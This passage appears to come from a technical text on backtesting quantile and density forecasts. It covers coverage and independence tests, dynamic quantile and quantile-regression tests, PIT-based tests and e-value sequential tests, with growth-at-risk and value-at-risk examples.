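The first forecast is fully optimal. The second is the long-run 0.05-quantile of Y, repeated on every date. It has correct coverage and is autocalibrated, since a constant forecast gives users no information to condition on. But it isn't fully optimal, because anyone who knows that μ is −1 also knows that the risk of a hit is almost twice the stated 5%.

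The third forecast moves twice as much with μ as it should. Its average coverage is also correct, but it isn't autocalibrated, because hits occur too often when the forecast is high and hardly ever when it is low.

The second and third forecasts have the same coverage and the same expected loss, but only the third can be corrected without new information. If q is the third forecast, the fully optimal forecast is −0.48 + 0.5q. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, describe a calibrated forecast as one that users can take "at face value". *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* defends autocalibration as a standard in its own right, partly because full optimality is often too demanding. Autocalibration is also easier to test, since an evaluator needs only the forecasts and the outcomes, whereas testing full optimality requires F_t, which is usually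 large and unknown to her.

### Coverage and order are separate properties

Let Y be uniform on [0,1], and toss a coin that has nothing to do with Y. A forecaster issues these quantiles:

| Coin | 0.4-quantile forecast | 0.6-quantile forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Tails | 0 | 1 |

Because Y is uniform, the probability of a hit equals the forecast itself. Average coverage is therefore (0.8 + 0)/2 = 40% at the lower level and (0.2 + 1)/2 = 60% at the higher one, which matches the nominal levels. But the forecasts cross whenever the coin lands heads, since the lower-level forecast is 0.8 and the higher-level forecast is 0.2. If the forecaster sorts them, coverage becomes 10% and 90%.

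These forecasts are clearly wrong, since the true quantiles are always 0.4 and 0.6, and neither forecast is autocalibrated. But autocalibration at both levels would not guarantee that the forecasts are in order. The earlier 0.4- and 0.6-quantile forecasts from models with different information were both autocalibrated and still crossed. Full optimality for the same information at both levels would guarantee order. Forecasts can also be in order without having correct coverage, like those of the forecaster who always announced growth of 10 to 14%.

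### Counting hits

Banks and their regulators developed most of the tests for a single level. They use a low quantile of a portfolio's returns, which they call value-at-risk, to decide how much capital a bank must hold, and they call the tests backtests. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed one of the earliest. Its null hypothesis is that every forecast has probability τ of a hit, independently of the others. With x hits in n forecasts and p̂ = x/n, the statistic is

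LR = 2[ x ln(p̂/τ) + (n − x) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − τ)) ].

The test statistic is zero when observed coverage equals τ and grows as coverage moves away from τ in either direction. In large samples it has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom under the null, so the 5% critical value is 3.84.

Suppose that growth fell at or below the 0.05-quantile 9 times in 100 forecasts. The statistic is

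2[ 9 ln(0.09/0.05) + 91 ln(0.91/0.95) ] = 2(5.290 − 3.915) = 2.75,

which gives a p-value of about 0.10. Hits were almost twice as frequent as they should have been, and the test still does not reject. With 100 forecasts it accepts any number of hits from 2 to 9. If the true probability of a hit were 9%, it would reject only about 41% of the time.

A coverage test at the 5% quantile is weak because hits (outcomes below the forecast quantile) are rare. With 100 forecasts, the standard error of coverage is √(0.05 × 0.95/100), or 2.2 percentage points, which is nearly half of the 5% being tested. With 80 quarterly forecasts, a model passes with anywhere from 1 to 8 hits, or observed coverage of 1.25% to 10%.

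Daily data help, but banks usually test more extreme quantiles. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, reports Kupiec's calculations for a bank whose supposed 0.01-quantile is really its 0.03-quantile. A test detects this error about 65% of the time with one year of daily data and about 90% of the time with two. If returns are normal, the error makes the bank's capital charge 20% too small.

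Campbell also points out that the statistic is undefined when there are no hits, because it contains the logarithm of zero. Setting 0 × ln 0 to zero solves this. Another option is the statistic z = (p̂ − τ)/√(τ(1 − τ)/n), which is approximately standard normal. For 9 hits in 100 it equals 1.84, with a p-value of 0.07.

Kupiec's test uses only the number of hits, so their timing does not affect the result. A forecaster who repeats the long-run 0.05-quantile of growth every quarter will pass, although nearly all her hits may fall in recessions. The capital rules that Campbell reviews had the same weakness. Regulators counted a bank's hits at the 0.01-quantile over 250 trading days and raised its capital requirement from the fifth hit onwards, so four hits did not raise it, even if they fell on consecutive days.

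### The order of hits

Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, objected that most of the literature tested only average coverage, even when the spread of outcomes clearly changed over time. His independence test examines whether a hit is more likely just after another hit. Let n_ij be the number of times that state j follows state i on the next date, where 1 is a hit and 0 is no hit. Then π₀ = n₀₁/(n₀₀ + n₀₁) is the share of hits after a date without one, π₁ = n₁₁/(n₁₀ + n₁₁) is the share after a hit, and π is the share over all these pairs of dates. The null hypothesis is that the two underlying probabilities are equal, and the statistic is

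LR_ind = 2 ln [ (1 − π₀)^{n₀₀} π₀^{n₀₁} (1 − π₁)^{n₁₀} π₁^{n₁₁} / ( (1 − π)^{n₀₀+n₁₀} π^{n₀₁+n₁₁} ) ].

Like Kupiec's statistic, the independence statistic has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples. The independence test does not check whether coverage equals τ, so forecasters usually add the two statistics and compare the sum with a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, whose 5% critical value is 5.99. This joint test is called the conditional coverage test.

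If 100 forecasts of the 0.05-quantile produce exactly five hits, Kupiec's statistic is zero however the hits are arranged. If the hits fall in five consecutive quarters in the middle of the sample, then π₁ is 4/5, π₀ is 1/94, and the independence statistic is 23.5, so the test clearly rejects independence. If they instead fall in alternate quarters, spanning nine quarters in all, no hit directly follows another and the statistic drops to 0.5, the same as if the hits were spread over the full 25 years. The test misses this cluster because it compares only neighbouring quarters.

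Whether a quantile forecast should be tested for independence depends on its purpose. *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (2024) argues that a forecast of the long-run quantile should be tested only for coverage, because it isn't meant to follow current conditions. It is fair to test growth-at-risk forecasts for independence too, because they are useful only if they move with those conditions.

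Correct coverage and independent hits do not guarantee an accurate value-at-risk, although Campbell calls them a "complete characterization" of one. *CAViaR* (Engle and Manganelli, 2004) had already given a counterexample, in which a forecaster draws a random number on each date and announces a huge positive quantile with probability τ and a huge negative one otherwise. Almost every outcome falls below the first and above the second. The hits are independent and have the correct frequency, so the forecasts pass both tests, but anyone who sees the forecast knows almost for certain whether a hit will follow. The forecasts from the coin toss pass for the same reason, as long as outcomes and tosses are independent from date to date.

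### Hits and earlier information

Engle and Manganelli's dynamic quantile test closes this gap by relating hits to anything that the forecaster knew in advance. The null hypothesis is

E[ (I_{t+h} − τ) X_t ] = 0,

where X_t is a list of variables known at date t. It normally includes a constant, the forecast itself and some earlier hits. To compute the statistic, the evaluator regresses I − τ on these variables by ordinary least squares and obtains coefficients b̂. Then

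DQ = b̂′X′X b̂ / (τ(1 − τ)),

where each row of the matrix X holds the variables for one forecast. In large samples, DQ has a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are variables. With only a constant, it reduces to the square of z, so it is then just another coverage test.

The coin-toss forecasts fail this test even in small samples. For the 0.4-quantile, the probability of a hit is 40 percentage points too high on heads and 40 points too low on tails, so the errors can be predicted from the forecast. With a constant and the forecast in X_t, the test statistic is about 67 for 100 forecasts, compared with a critical value of 5.99.

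Engle and Manganelli's own results show that the number of hits can reveal little about the quality of quantile forecasts. They tested 0.01-quantile forecasts of daily returns over 500 days, with a constant, the forecast and four earlier hits as the test's regressors. One model for General Motors shares and another for the S&P 500 both had a hit rate of 1.2%, but the p-value was 0.93 for General Motors and 0.0035 for the S&P 500. The S&P 500 forecasts came from an adaptive rule much like the quantile tracker, which keeps average coverage close to its target but makes almost no use of the size of the returns.

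The dynamic quantile test can also detect clusters that Christoffersen's test misses. *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (2026) applies both to 572 days of 0.01-quantile forecasts. The p-value is 0.017 for the dynamic quantile test and 0.137 for Christoffersen's conditional coverage test, which has only 43% power against moderate clustering in that setting.

A pass on the dynamic quantile test means only that the chosen variables did not predict the hits linearly. Suppose μ in the table above is independent from date to date and the forecaster always announces −2.326. Earlier hits then contain no information about the next one, so a test based on them rejects no more often than it would for a perfect forecast. If the evaluator includes μ among the variables, the statistic averages more than 11 over 100 forecasts, again against a critical value of 5.99. For growth-at-risk,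 she should include the financial conditions index and current growth, since a fully optimal forecast would already reflect them. But with four or five hits in the sample, the chi-squared approximation soon becomes poor as she adds variables.

### Regressing outcomes on the forecast

Tests based on hits treat an outcome just below the forecast in the same way as one far below it. Gaglianone, Lima and colleagues (2009), in *Evaluating Value-at-Risk models via Quantile Regression*, use the outcomes themselves. They adapt a method that Mincer and Zarnowitz introduced in 1969 for forecasts of the mean, and run a quantile regression of outcomes on a constant and the forecast:

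Q(τ | q_t) = α + βq_t.

If the forecast is autocalibrated, the τ-quantile of the outcome given q_t is q_t itself, so the null hypothesis is α = 0 and β = 1. The test statistic is

W = n θ̂′[ τ(1 − τ) H⁻¹JH⁻¹ ]⁻¹ θ̂, with θ̂ = (α̂, β̂ − 1)′.

Here J and H are the matrices from the test for crossing, now with the constant and the forecast as predictors. In large samples W has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom.

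The coefficients show how the forecast goes wrong, which a hit rate does not. For the forecast that overreacts to μ, the true intercept is −0.48 and the true slope is 0.5. A slope below 1 means the forecast moves too much, and a slope above 1 means it moves too little. For the 0.4-quantile in the coin-toss example, the intercept is 0.4 and the slope is zero, because the forecast contains no information about the outcome. The fitted line is also a recalibrated forecast, though users should check it on later data before relying on it.

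Gaglianone and colleagues compared the four tests on 5,000 simulated series of daily returns whose volatility changed over time. One forecast was the true quantile, and the other was the quantile of the previous 250 days' returns, which they describe as by far the most popular method among commercial banks. This second forecast changes slowly, so it is similar to the constant forecast. The table gives rejection rates at the 5% significance level for forecasts of the 0.05-quantile. For the wrong forecast, they adjusted the critical values so that each test would reject the true quantile exactly 5% of the time.

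| Test | True quantile, 250 days | Wrong forecast, 250 days | Wrong forecast, 1,000 days | Wrong forecast, 2,500 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kupiec | 3.6% | 6.8% | 26.7% | 42.3% |
| Christoffersen (conditional coverage) | 4.0% | 14.2% | 31.9% | 50.9% |
| Dynamic quantile | 7.1% | 17.9% | 45.4% | 76.9% |
| Mincer–Zarnowitz | 7.0% | 21.5% | 64.4% | 88.3% |

The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression detects the wrong forecast most often at every sample size. Its advantage over the dynamic quantile test should fade in very large samples, because Gaglianone and colleagues show that the two tests are then equivalent if the dynamic quantile test uses only a constant and the forecast. In *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality*, the two tests give very similar p-values for forecasts of S&P 500 returns, but the p-values from Christoffersen's test differ.

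The first two columns of rejection rates matter more to a growth forecaster, because 250 quarters are more than 60 years. Even with 250 forecasts, no test in the table detects the error more than about a fifth of the time. The 0.01-quantile is hard to estimate because so few outcomes lie near it. As a result, with 250 observations, no test has power above 10% at that quantile, and the Mincer–Zarnowitz test rejects the true quantile 12.5% of the time.

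The regression has other limits. It fits a straight line, so a forecast that is too high in the middle of its range and too low at both ends can still have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. It cannot test a constant forecast, because the slope is undefined. And because the null hypothesis is autocalibration, a forecast that ignores relevant information can satisfy it. *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* therefore suggests adding other variables known at the forecast date to the regression and testing whether their coefficients are zero. As with the dynamic quantile test, the evaluator has to guess in advance which variables matter. The paper also extends the test to cover many quantile levels and horizons together.

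### Overlapping horizons

These tests assume that hits under a correct forecast are independent, which is true one period ahead but not at longer horizons. A forecaster who issues a year-ahead forecast every quarter does not yet know the outcomes of her last three forecasts. If a financial crisis breaks out next quarter, growth may fall below all the quantiles she issued in the preceding year, however good they were.

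If a forecast made at date t is fully optimal, the probability of a hit is τ given everything known at that date. That information includes any hit whose outcome date is t or earlier, so hits at least h periods apart are uncorrelated. A hit fewer than h periods earlier is not yet known at date t, so optimal h-step forecasts can produce correlated hits up to h − 1 periods apart.

The correlation between hits can be large. Suppose that quarterly growth rates are independent and normal, so that the optimal 0.05-quantile of average growth over the next four quarters is a constant. Neighbouring outcomes share three of their four quarters, so their correlation is 0.75. The correlation between hits is then 0.41 one quarter apart, 0.20 two quarters apart, 0.08 three quarters apart and zero beyond that. After one hit, the probability of another in the next quarter is 44%. Christoffersen's test would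 therefore tend to reject this forecast even though it is optimal.

Coverage tests also reject too often. The variance of the hit rate is approximately

(1/n)[ γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γ_{h−1}) ],

where γ₀ is τ(1 − τ) and γ_k is the covariance between hits k periods apart. In this example the term in brackets is 2.4 times γ₀, so 100 overlapping forecasts are worth about 42 independent ones. The standard error of coverage rises from 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points. For 9 hits in 100, z falls from 1.84 to 1.19 and the p-value rises from 0.07 to 0.23. Without the correction, a nominal 5% test would reject a perfect forecast roughly 20% of the time.

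The simplest solution is to test every fourth forecast. The hits of an optimal forecast are then independent again, but only 25 of the 100 forecasts remain. With so few, Kupiec's test at the 0.05-quantile would not reject even if there were no hits.

To compute a robust variance, the evaluator keeps all the forecasts and estimates the covariances γ_k from the data. The estimated sum can be negative in a small sample, so forecasters often give the more distant covariances less weight, as in the Newey–West estimator. The same correction replaces τ(1 − τ)X′X in the dynamic quantile test and τ(1 − τ)J in the Mincer–Zarnowitz test with estimates that allow for correlation between nearby dates. In the dynamic quantile test, the evaluator must also drop any earlier hit that was not yet known at the forecast date, which for year-ahead forecasts means the last three.

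A block bootstrap avoids estimating these variances. *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* uses the following version for the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression:

1. Estimate α̂ and β̂ and compute n[α̂² + (β̂ − 1)²].
2. Draw a block-bootstrap sample of forecast–outcome pairs, as long as the original.
3. Estimate the regression on the new sample, which gives α* and β*, and compute n[(α* − α̂)² + (β* − β̂)²].
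4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and reject if the statistic from step 1 exceeds the 95% quantile of those from step 3.

Step 3 measures distances from the original estimates, not from 0 and 1, because the new samples are drawn from data in which α̂ and β̂ are the best-fitting values. The spread of α* and β* around α̂ and β̂ approximates the sampling noise in those estimates. This version treats the forecasts as given, so it ignores error in the coefficients used to produce them.

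Resampling neighbouring pairs in blocks preserves their dependence within each block but breaks it where two blocks meet. In the growth example, the bootstrap standard error of coverage would be about 12% too small with blocks of 4 and about 6% too small with blocks of 8. In the simulations of *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality*, blocks of 4 worked well for hundreds of monthly observations and blocks of 10 for thousands of daily ones, and changing the block length made little difference. Choosing a length is harder with 100 year-ahead forecasts, because they contain only about a dozen separate blocks of 8.

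## Calibration of the whole set of quantiles

Quantiles that each pass their own test do not necessarily form a calibrated distribution. Separate tests also raise the risk of a false alarm. If a forecaster tests five correct quantiles, each at the 5% significance level, the chance that at least one fails is between 5% and 25%, depending on how strongly the tests are correlated.

### Probabilistic calibration, marginal calibration and autocalibration

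Let F be the forecast distribution function, which changes from date to date, and let Y be a continuous outcome. The probability integral transform (PIT) is Z = F(Y), the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than the one that occurred. If growth comes out exactly at the forecast median, for example, the PIT is 0.5. A forecast distribution can be calibrated in several senses:

- Probabilistic calibration: P(Z ≤ τ) = τ for every τ, so the PIT is uniform on [0,1]. Since Z ≤ τ exactly when Y is at or below the forecast τ-quantile, this means correct average coverage at every level.
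- Marginal calibration: E[F(y)] = P(Y ≤ y) for every y. The average forecast probability of negative growth, for instance, equals the long-run frequency of negative growth.
- Autocalibration: P(Y ≤ y | F) = F(y) for every y. Over all the dates with the same forecast distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution.

Gneiting and Resin prove that autocalibration implies both probabilistic and marginal calibration. Neither implies the other, and the two together do not imply autocalibration.

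Quantile calibration applies the single-level standard at all levels, so every quantile must be autocalibrated given its own value. If the forecast distribution functions are continuous and strictly increasing over a common range, autocalibration implies quantile calibration, which in turn implies probabilistic calibration. If the forecaster also chooses from a countable list of distributions, quantile calibration implies marginal calibration and is equivalent to threshold calibration, P(Y ≤ t | F(t)) = F(t). Under threshold calibration, for example, growth is negative 20% of the time when the forecast probability of negative growth is 20%. Gneiting and Resin suspect that the countable list is unnecessary but have not proved it.

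Even if a forecast distribution is autocalibrated, some summaries of it can mislead a user who sees nothing else. In the earlier model Y = μ + ε, the perfect forecast is normal with mean μ and variance 1, so its interquartile range is always 1.35. A user who sees only that range learns nothing about μ, so for her Y has variance 2 and an interquartile range of 1.91. This problem affects measures of spread, but not quantiles, means or event probabilities.

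### Errors that cancel in a flat histogram

The usual check of probabilistic calibration is a histogram of the PITs, which should be flat. One of Gneiting and Resin's counterexamples shows how it can be flat even when the forecasts are wrong. Suppose growth always lies between 0 and 3% and the forecaster issues the distributions A, B and C equally often. Both the stated and the true probabilities are spread evenly within each interval.

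| Forecast | Stated: 0–1%, 1–2%, 2–3% | True: 0–1%, 1–2%, 2–3% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| B | 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| C | 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

The 0.25-quantile is 0.5 under A and 1 under B and C. The true probability of growth at or below this quantile is 25% under A, 10% under B and 40% under C, for an average of 25%. At the median, the true probability is 50% under all three. At the 0.75-quantile, the probabilities are 60%, 90% and 75%, for an average of 75%. The average probability rises linearly between these levels, so the PIT is exactly uniform. The forecasts are also marginally calibrated, because each interval has an average probability of one third in both columns.

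Yet B and C are both badly wrong. Both have a 0.25-quantile of 1%, but the true value is 1.19% under B and 0.63% under C. The histogram is flat only because it pools dates with too few hits and dates with too many.

Each of the three quartiles is even autocalibrated on its own. A user who sees only a 0.25-quantile of 1% cannot tell B from C, and given that forecast alone, the probability of a hit is 25%. She can tell them apart if she also sees the median, which is 1.5% under B and 2% under C. Tests that relate each quartile only to its own forecast value would therefore miss the error, however long the sample. The error does appear at other quantile levels. For example, the 0.625-quantile under A is 1.5%, but the probability that growth is at or below 1.5% is only 55%.

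Gneiting and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulation of 10,000 forecasts in the model Y = μ + ε. One forecaster, based on an example by Hamill, picks at random among three normal distributions: one whose mean is 0.5 too high, one whose mean is 0.5 too low, and one whose standard deviation is 1.3 instead of 1. Coverage of the 0.05-quantile is 12.6%, 1.6% and 1.6% in these cases, or 5.3% on average. The distribution function of the PIT differs from uniform by at most 0.0032. A gap of that size would reach the 5% critical value of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of uniformity, only with about 180,000 forecasts.

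No single test can cover everything that autocalibration requires, so a forecaster has to choose which departures to look for. Bröcker (2022), in *Uniform calibration tests for forecasting systems with small lead time*, notes that calibration is in general a hypothesis about an entire functional relationship rather than a finite number of parameters.

### Counting outcomes between the quantiles

The simplest joint test needs only the quantiles. Forecasts at the levels 0.05, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.95 cut the line into five bins, with probabilities of 5, 20, 50, 20 and 5%. Suppose that the forecaster has 200 independent forecasts:

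| Bin | Expected | Observed | (Observed − expected)²/expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the 0.05-quantile | 10 | 18 | 6.40 |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | 40 | 36 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 100 | 88 | 1.44 |
| 0.75 to 0.95 | 40 | 40 | 0.00 |
| Above the 0.95-quantile | 10 | 18 | 6.40 |

The last column adds up to 14.6. If the forecasts are correct, this sum has approximately a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of bins. The p-value is about 0.006, so we reject the hypothesis that the forecasts are correct. Nearly all of the statistic comes from the two tails, where outcomes were almost twice as frequent as forecast, so the forecast distributions were too narrow.

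The bins are well defined only if the quantiles are in order. If the forecasts at levels 0.05 and 0.25 are 1.2% and 0.7%, growth of 1% is both below the 0.05-quantile and above the 0.25-quantile, so it falls in two bins. Subtracting the numbers of hits at neighbouring levels avoids the double count but hides the crossing. The earlier coin-toss forecasts at levels 0.4 and 0.6 had correct coverage, so subtraction would put 40, 20 and 40% of outcomes in the three bins, exactly the nominal shares. After sorting, the true shares are 10, 80 and 10%. The forecaster should therefore sort the quantiles first and state that the test applies to the sorted forecasts.

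The test does not use the order of the outcomes or their position within each bin. The chi-squared approximation also requires independent forecasts and becomes unreliable when expected counts are much below 5. With 80 quarterly forecasts, the expected count in each tail bin is only 4.

### Tests based on the PIT

A complete forecast distribution gives an exact PIT for every outcome. *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management* (Diebold, Gunther and Tay, 1998) introduced PITs to economic forecasting. It proves that the PITs are independent as well as uniform if each one-step-ahead density is the true density given the past. They are independent because the PIT of a correct forecast is uniform whatever happened before, so earlier PITs cannot help to predict it.

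Diebold and colleagues prefer graphs to formal tests, because a rejection alone does not reveal what is wrong. They plot a histogram of the PITs to check uniformity, and the correlations of the PITs and their powers over time to check independence. They tried this on 8,000 simulated daily returns with changing volatility and heavy-tailed shocks, using the first half for estimation and the second half for evaluation:

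| Forecast | PIT histogram | Squared deviations of the PIT from its mean |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal every day | Too many in the centre and both tails | Strongly correlated over time |
| Estimated long-run distribution every day | Almost flat | Strongly correlated over time |
| Changing volatility, normal shocks | Slight excess in the centre and both tails | No visible correlation |
| Changing volatility, heavy-tailed shocks | Flat | No visible correlation |

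The long-run distribution has an almost perfect PIT histogram, although it ignores whether markets are calm or turbulent. This flaw shows up only in the correlations. Even independent, uniform PITs, like independent hits, do not prove that a forecast uses all the available information.

Like hits, the PITs of correct forecasts h periods ahead are correlated. Diebold and colleagues suggest splitting the PITs into h series, each containing every h-th one. They test each series at the significance level divided by h and reject the forecasts if any series fails. With 100 quarterly forecasts made a year ahead and an overall level of 5%, this means four tests at the 1.25% level, each with only 25 forecasts and therefore little power.

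The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test turns the visual check of uniformity into a formal one. Its statistic for P forecasts is

κ = √P · max_r |share of PITs at or below r − r|,

and its 5% critical value is 1.36 in large samples. For 100 forecasts, the observed distribution function must therefore be at least 13.6 percentage points from the diagonal at some r. The Cramér–von Mises test adds up the squared gaps over all r instead of taking the largest.

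Berkowitz (1999), in *Evaluating the Forecasts of Risk Models*, argued that the available tests did not suit the usual sample sizes. His alternative converts each PIT to z̃ = Φ⁻¹(Z), which has a standard normal distribution if Z is uniform. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014), in *Evaluating predictive densities of US output growth and inflation*, write the test in terms of the regression

z̃_{t+1} − m = ρ(z̃_t − m) + error,

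where m is the mean of z̃. A likelihood-ratio test checks jointly that m = 0, that the variance is 1 and that ρ = 0. It has a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, so the 5% critical value is 7.81.

Suppose growth is normal with a standard deviation of 2 points, but the forecaster uses 1.6. The transformed PITs then have a standard deviation of 1.25. If a sample of 100 matches this exactly, with m and ρ at zero, the statistic is

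100(1.25² − 1 − ln 1.25²) = 11.6,

and Berkowitz's test rejects. The 0.05-quantile has a true coverage of 9.4%, and Kupiec's test does not reject even 9 hits in 100. The true distribution function of the PIT is at most 5.4 points from the diagonal, far short of the 13.6 that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test requires.

Berkowitz's test gains this power by checking only the mean, the variance and the correlation between neighbouring dates. It cannot detect a skewed z̃ that has the right mean and variance. For densities made from quantiles, the result also depends on the assumed tails. In the earlier example, where the 0.05- and 0.25-quantiles were −2 and 1, growth of −8% gives a z̃ of −3.6 with the normal tail and −2.5 with the Student t tail. If a density stops at −10%, any lower outcome has a PIT of zero and a z̃ of minus infinity.

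### Is the model right, or are the issued forecasts right?

Before using any of these tests, the forecaster must decide what to test. Suppose that growth is normal and independent over time, with a constant mean and variance. She estimates both from the latest 20 observations and forecasts a normal distribution with those values. Her model is correct, but her estimates are noisy, so growth falls below her 0.05-quantile 6.3% of the time and below her 0.01-quantile 1.8%.

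One null hypothesis is that the model is correct at its limiting parameter values θ†, which the estimates would approach with unlimited data:

P(Y ≤ y | x) = F(y | x, θ†).

Another is that the forecasts are correct as issued, with parameters θ̂_t estimated from R observations:

P(Y ≤ y | everything known at date t) = F(y | x_t, θ̂_t).

In this example the hypothesis about the model is true and the hypothesis about the issued forecasts is false.

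Corradi and Swanson (2005), in *Predictive Density Evaluation*, test the model with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. The usual critical value of 1.36 does not apply, because noise in the parameter estimates θ̂_t changes the statistic's distribution in a way that depends on the model and the data. They instead obtain critical values from a block bootstrap that re-estimates the parameters on each bootstrap sample.

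Their hypothesis also concerns only the information x that the forecaster chose. Suppose growth depends on its last two values but the model includes only the latest one. If growth given that one value is normal, as the model assumes, the PITs are uniform but correlated over time. A test that requires independent PITs will reject the model's distribution even though it is correct for the information used. Corradi and Swanson's critical values allow for this correlation.

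Rossi and Sekhposyan (2016), in *Alternative Tests for Correct Specification of Conditional Predictive Densities*, test the forecasts as issued. Their null hypothesis is that one-step-ahead PITs, including any estimation error, are independent and uniform, so the standard critical values need no correction for that error. The test evaluates the model and its estimation method together, so the same model may pass with an estimation window of 100 observations and fail with one of 20. The theory requires the window length to stay bounded as the number of forecasts grows, which allows rolling and fixed windows but not the expanding window in *Vulnerable Growth*.

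Rossi and Sekhposyan state the hypothesis that the forecast distribution is the true distribution given everything known at the forecast date. But their Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Cramér–von Mises statistics detect only PITs that are not uniform, so they miss errors that cancel out, as in forecasts A, B and C.

They also give critical values for part of the distribution, such as PITs below 0.25, which suits growth-at-risk. For longer horizons, they estimate the correlation between the PITs and simulate critical values that allow for it. In their simulations of two-step-ahead forecasts, this version of the test rejected correct forecasts slightly too often, particularly with short estimation windows.

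Someone who relies on published forecasts should care about the forecasts as issued, since no one can use the limiting parameter values. The forecaster may want to test both the model and the issued forecasts. If the model passes and the issued forecasts fail, she needs more data or wider distributions to allow for estimation error, not a new functional form. The distinction disappears if the estimation sample is very large relative to the evaluation sample, because estimation error is then negligible.

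### One regression test for all levels and horizons

PIT tests at a given horizon combine the quantile levels without conditioning on the value of the forecast. The Mincer–Zarnowitz quantile regression conditions on that value, but only at a single level. *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* runs this regression for every level τ_k and horizon h, and tests the joint null hypothesis that every intercept α_h(τ_k) is 0 and every slope β_h(τ_k) is 1.

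With five levels and four horizons, there are 20 regressions and 40 coefficients. A conventional Wald test would need the covariance matrix of all 40, which has 820 different entries, far too many to estimate from 100 forecasts. The joint test instead treats the hypothesis as 40 moment equalities, statements that α_h(τ_k) and β_h(τ_k) − 1 are zero, and adds up the squared departures over P forecast dates:

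U = P Σ [α̂_h(τ_k)² + (β̂_h(τ_k) − 1)²].

The critical value comes from the same block bootstrap as in the single-level test. Each resampled outcome now keeps all 20 of its forecasts, which preserves the dependence between levels and horizons.

After a rejection, the forecaster can see how much each level and horizon contributed to U. The fitted line shows the direction of the error. For example, if α̂ + β̂q is below the forecast q at high values of q, the forecast quantile is too high when it predicts good times. In finance, this comparison shows whether a bank underestimates risk in calm markets or in turbulent ones.

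U does not divide the coefficients by their standard errors, so the noisier coefficients at extreme quantile levels contribute more even when the forecasts are correct. The forecaster should therefore compare each contribution with its own bootstrap distribution. The relative weight of intercepts and slopes also depends on the units. If she records growth as 0.025 instead of 2.5, each squared intercept shrinks by a factor of 10,000 while the slopes stay the same, so the test becomes almost entirely a test of the slopes. The bootstrap adjusts the critical value but cannot restore the lost power against wrong intercepts.

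The bootstrap treats the forecasts as given, so for an estimated model it is justified only if the evaluation sample is small relative to the estimation sample. In *Vulnerable Growth*, the condition fails because the first estimation sample has 80 quarters and the evaluation period has about 90. The condition isn't needed for survey forecasts or for models with a short rolling window, because the test takes those forecasts as issued.

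Quantile forecasts can pass the test without forming a distribution, because autocalibrated quantiles can cross. The quartiles of A, B and C also satisfy the null hypothesis, although the distributions are wrong. Adding the forecast median to the regression for the 0.25-quantile would reveal the error in this example, because the median distinguishes B from C.

### Tests that allow repeated checks

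An ordinary test is valid only if the forecaster fixes the sample size in advance. If she tests after each of ten equal batches of forecasts and stops at the first rejection, a nominal 5% test will reject a perfect forecast about 19% of the time. But a single test at the end can miss a forecast that is too high in the first half of the sample and too low in the second, because its PIT histogram over the whole sample can be nearly flat.

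*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) uses e-values to avoid this problem. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The forecaster can think of it as the payoff from betting one dollar against her own forecast at fair odds. She reinvests the proceeds at each date, so her capital is the product of the e-values so far. If the forecasts are calibrated, the probability that her capital ever reaches 1/a is at most a. She can therefore check her capital after every outcome and reject calibration at the 5% level as soon as it reaches 20.

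For a uniform PIT, any density on [0,1] gives a valid e-value, provided she chooses it before she sees the outcome. Return to the bins with probabilities of 5, 20, 50, 20 and 5%. Suppose she suspects that the distributions are too narrow and bets on probabilities of 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10%. Her capital doubles when an outcome lands in either tail, falls by a fifth when it lands in the middle bin, and otherwise stays the same. The expected multiple under the stated probabilities is

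0.10 × 2 + 0.40 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.8 = 1.

With the earlier counts of 36 outcomes in the tails and 88 in the middle, her capital after 200 forecasts is 2³⁶ × 0.8⁸⁸, or about 204. This is well above 20, and its reciprocal, about 0.005, is a valid p-value close to that of the chi-squared test.

But this bet happened to be a good one. If she had bet that the distributions were too wide, with probabilities of 2.5, 20, 55, 20 and 2.5%, she would have lost almost everything. She can instead put half of her initial stake on each of these two bets, which is valid because an average of e-values is also an e-value, and she would still finish with 102. Arnold and colleagues regard choosing the bets as the hard part, because any fair bet controls false rejections but a poor one has no power.

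Quantile forecasts bracket the PIT without determining it exactly. In the earlier example with quantiles of −2, 1, 2.5, 3.5 and 5, growth of 1.8% lies between the 0.25-quantile and the median, so the PIT is between 0.25 and 0.5 whatever the density looks like. Arnold and colleagues record both ends of this bracket for every outcome. They call ordered quantiles calibrated if the lower end tends to be no higher than a uniform variable and the upper end no lower. For a continuous outcome, these two conditions amount to correct coverage at every issued level. The condition on the lower end rules out too few hits, and the condition on the upper end rules out too many.

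These conditions can be tested without assumptions about tails or interpolation. When forecasts are calibrated, any increasing function that averages 1 over [0,1] has an expected value of at most 1 at the lower end of the bracket, because that end is never above the PIT. The function evaluated there is therefore a valid bet that outcomes are too high for the forecasts. Similarly, a decreasing function with the same average, evaluated at the upper end, is a valid bet that outcomes are too low.

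For horizons beyond one period, each bet may rely only on outcomes known at the forecast date. With year-ahead quarterly forecasts, an evaluator can compute four separate products, each using every fourth forecast, and reject if any of them reaches 80. The higher threshold keeps the overall probability of a false rejection at or below 5%.

### Average pinball loss and its components

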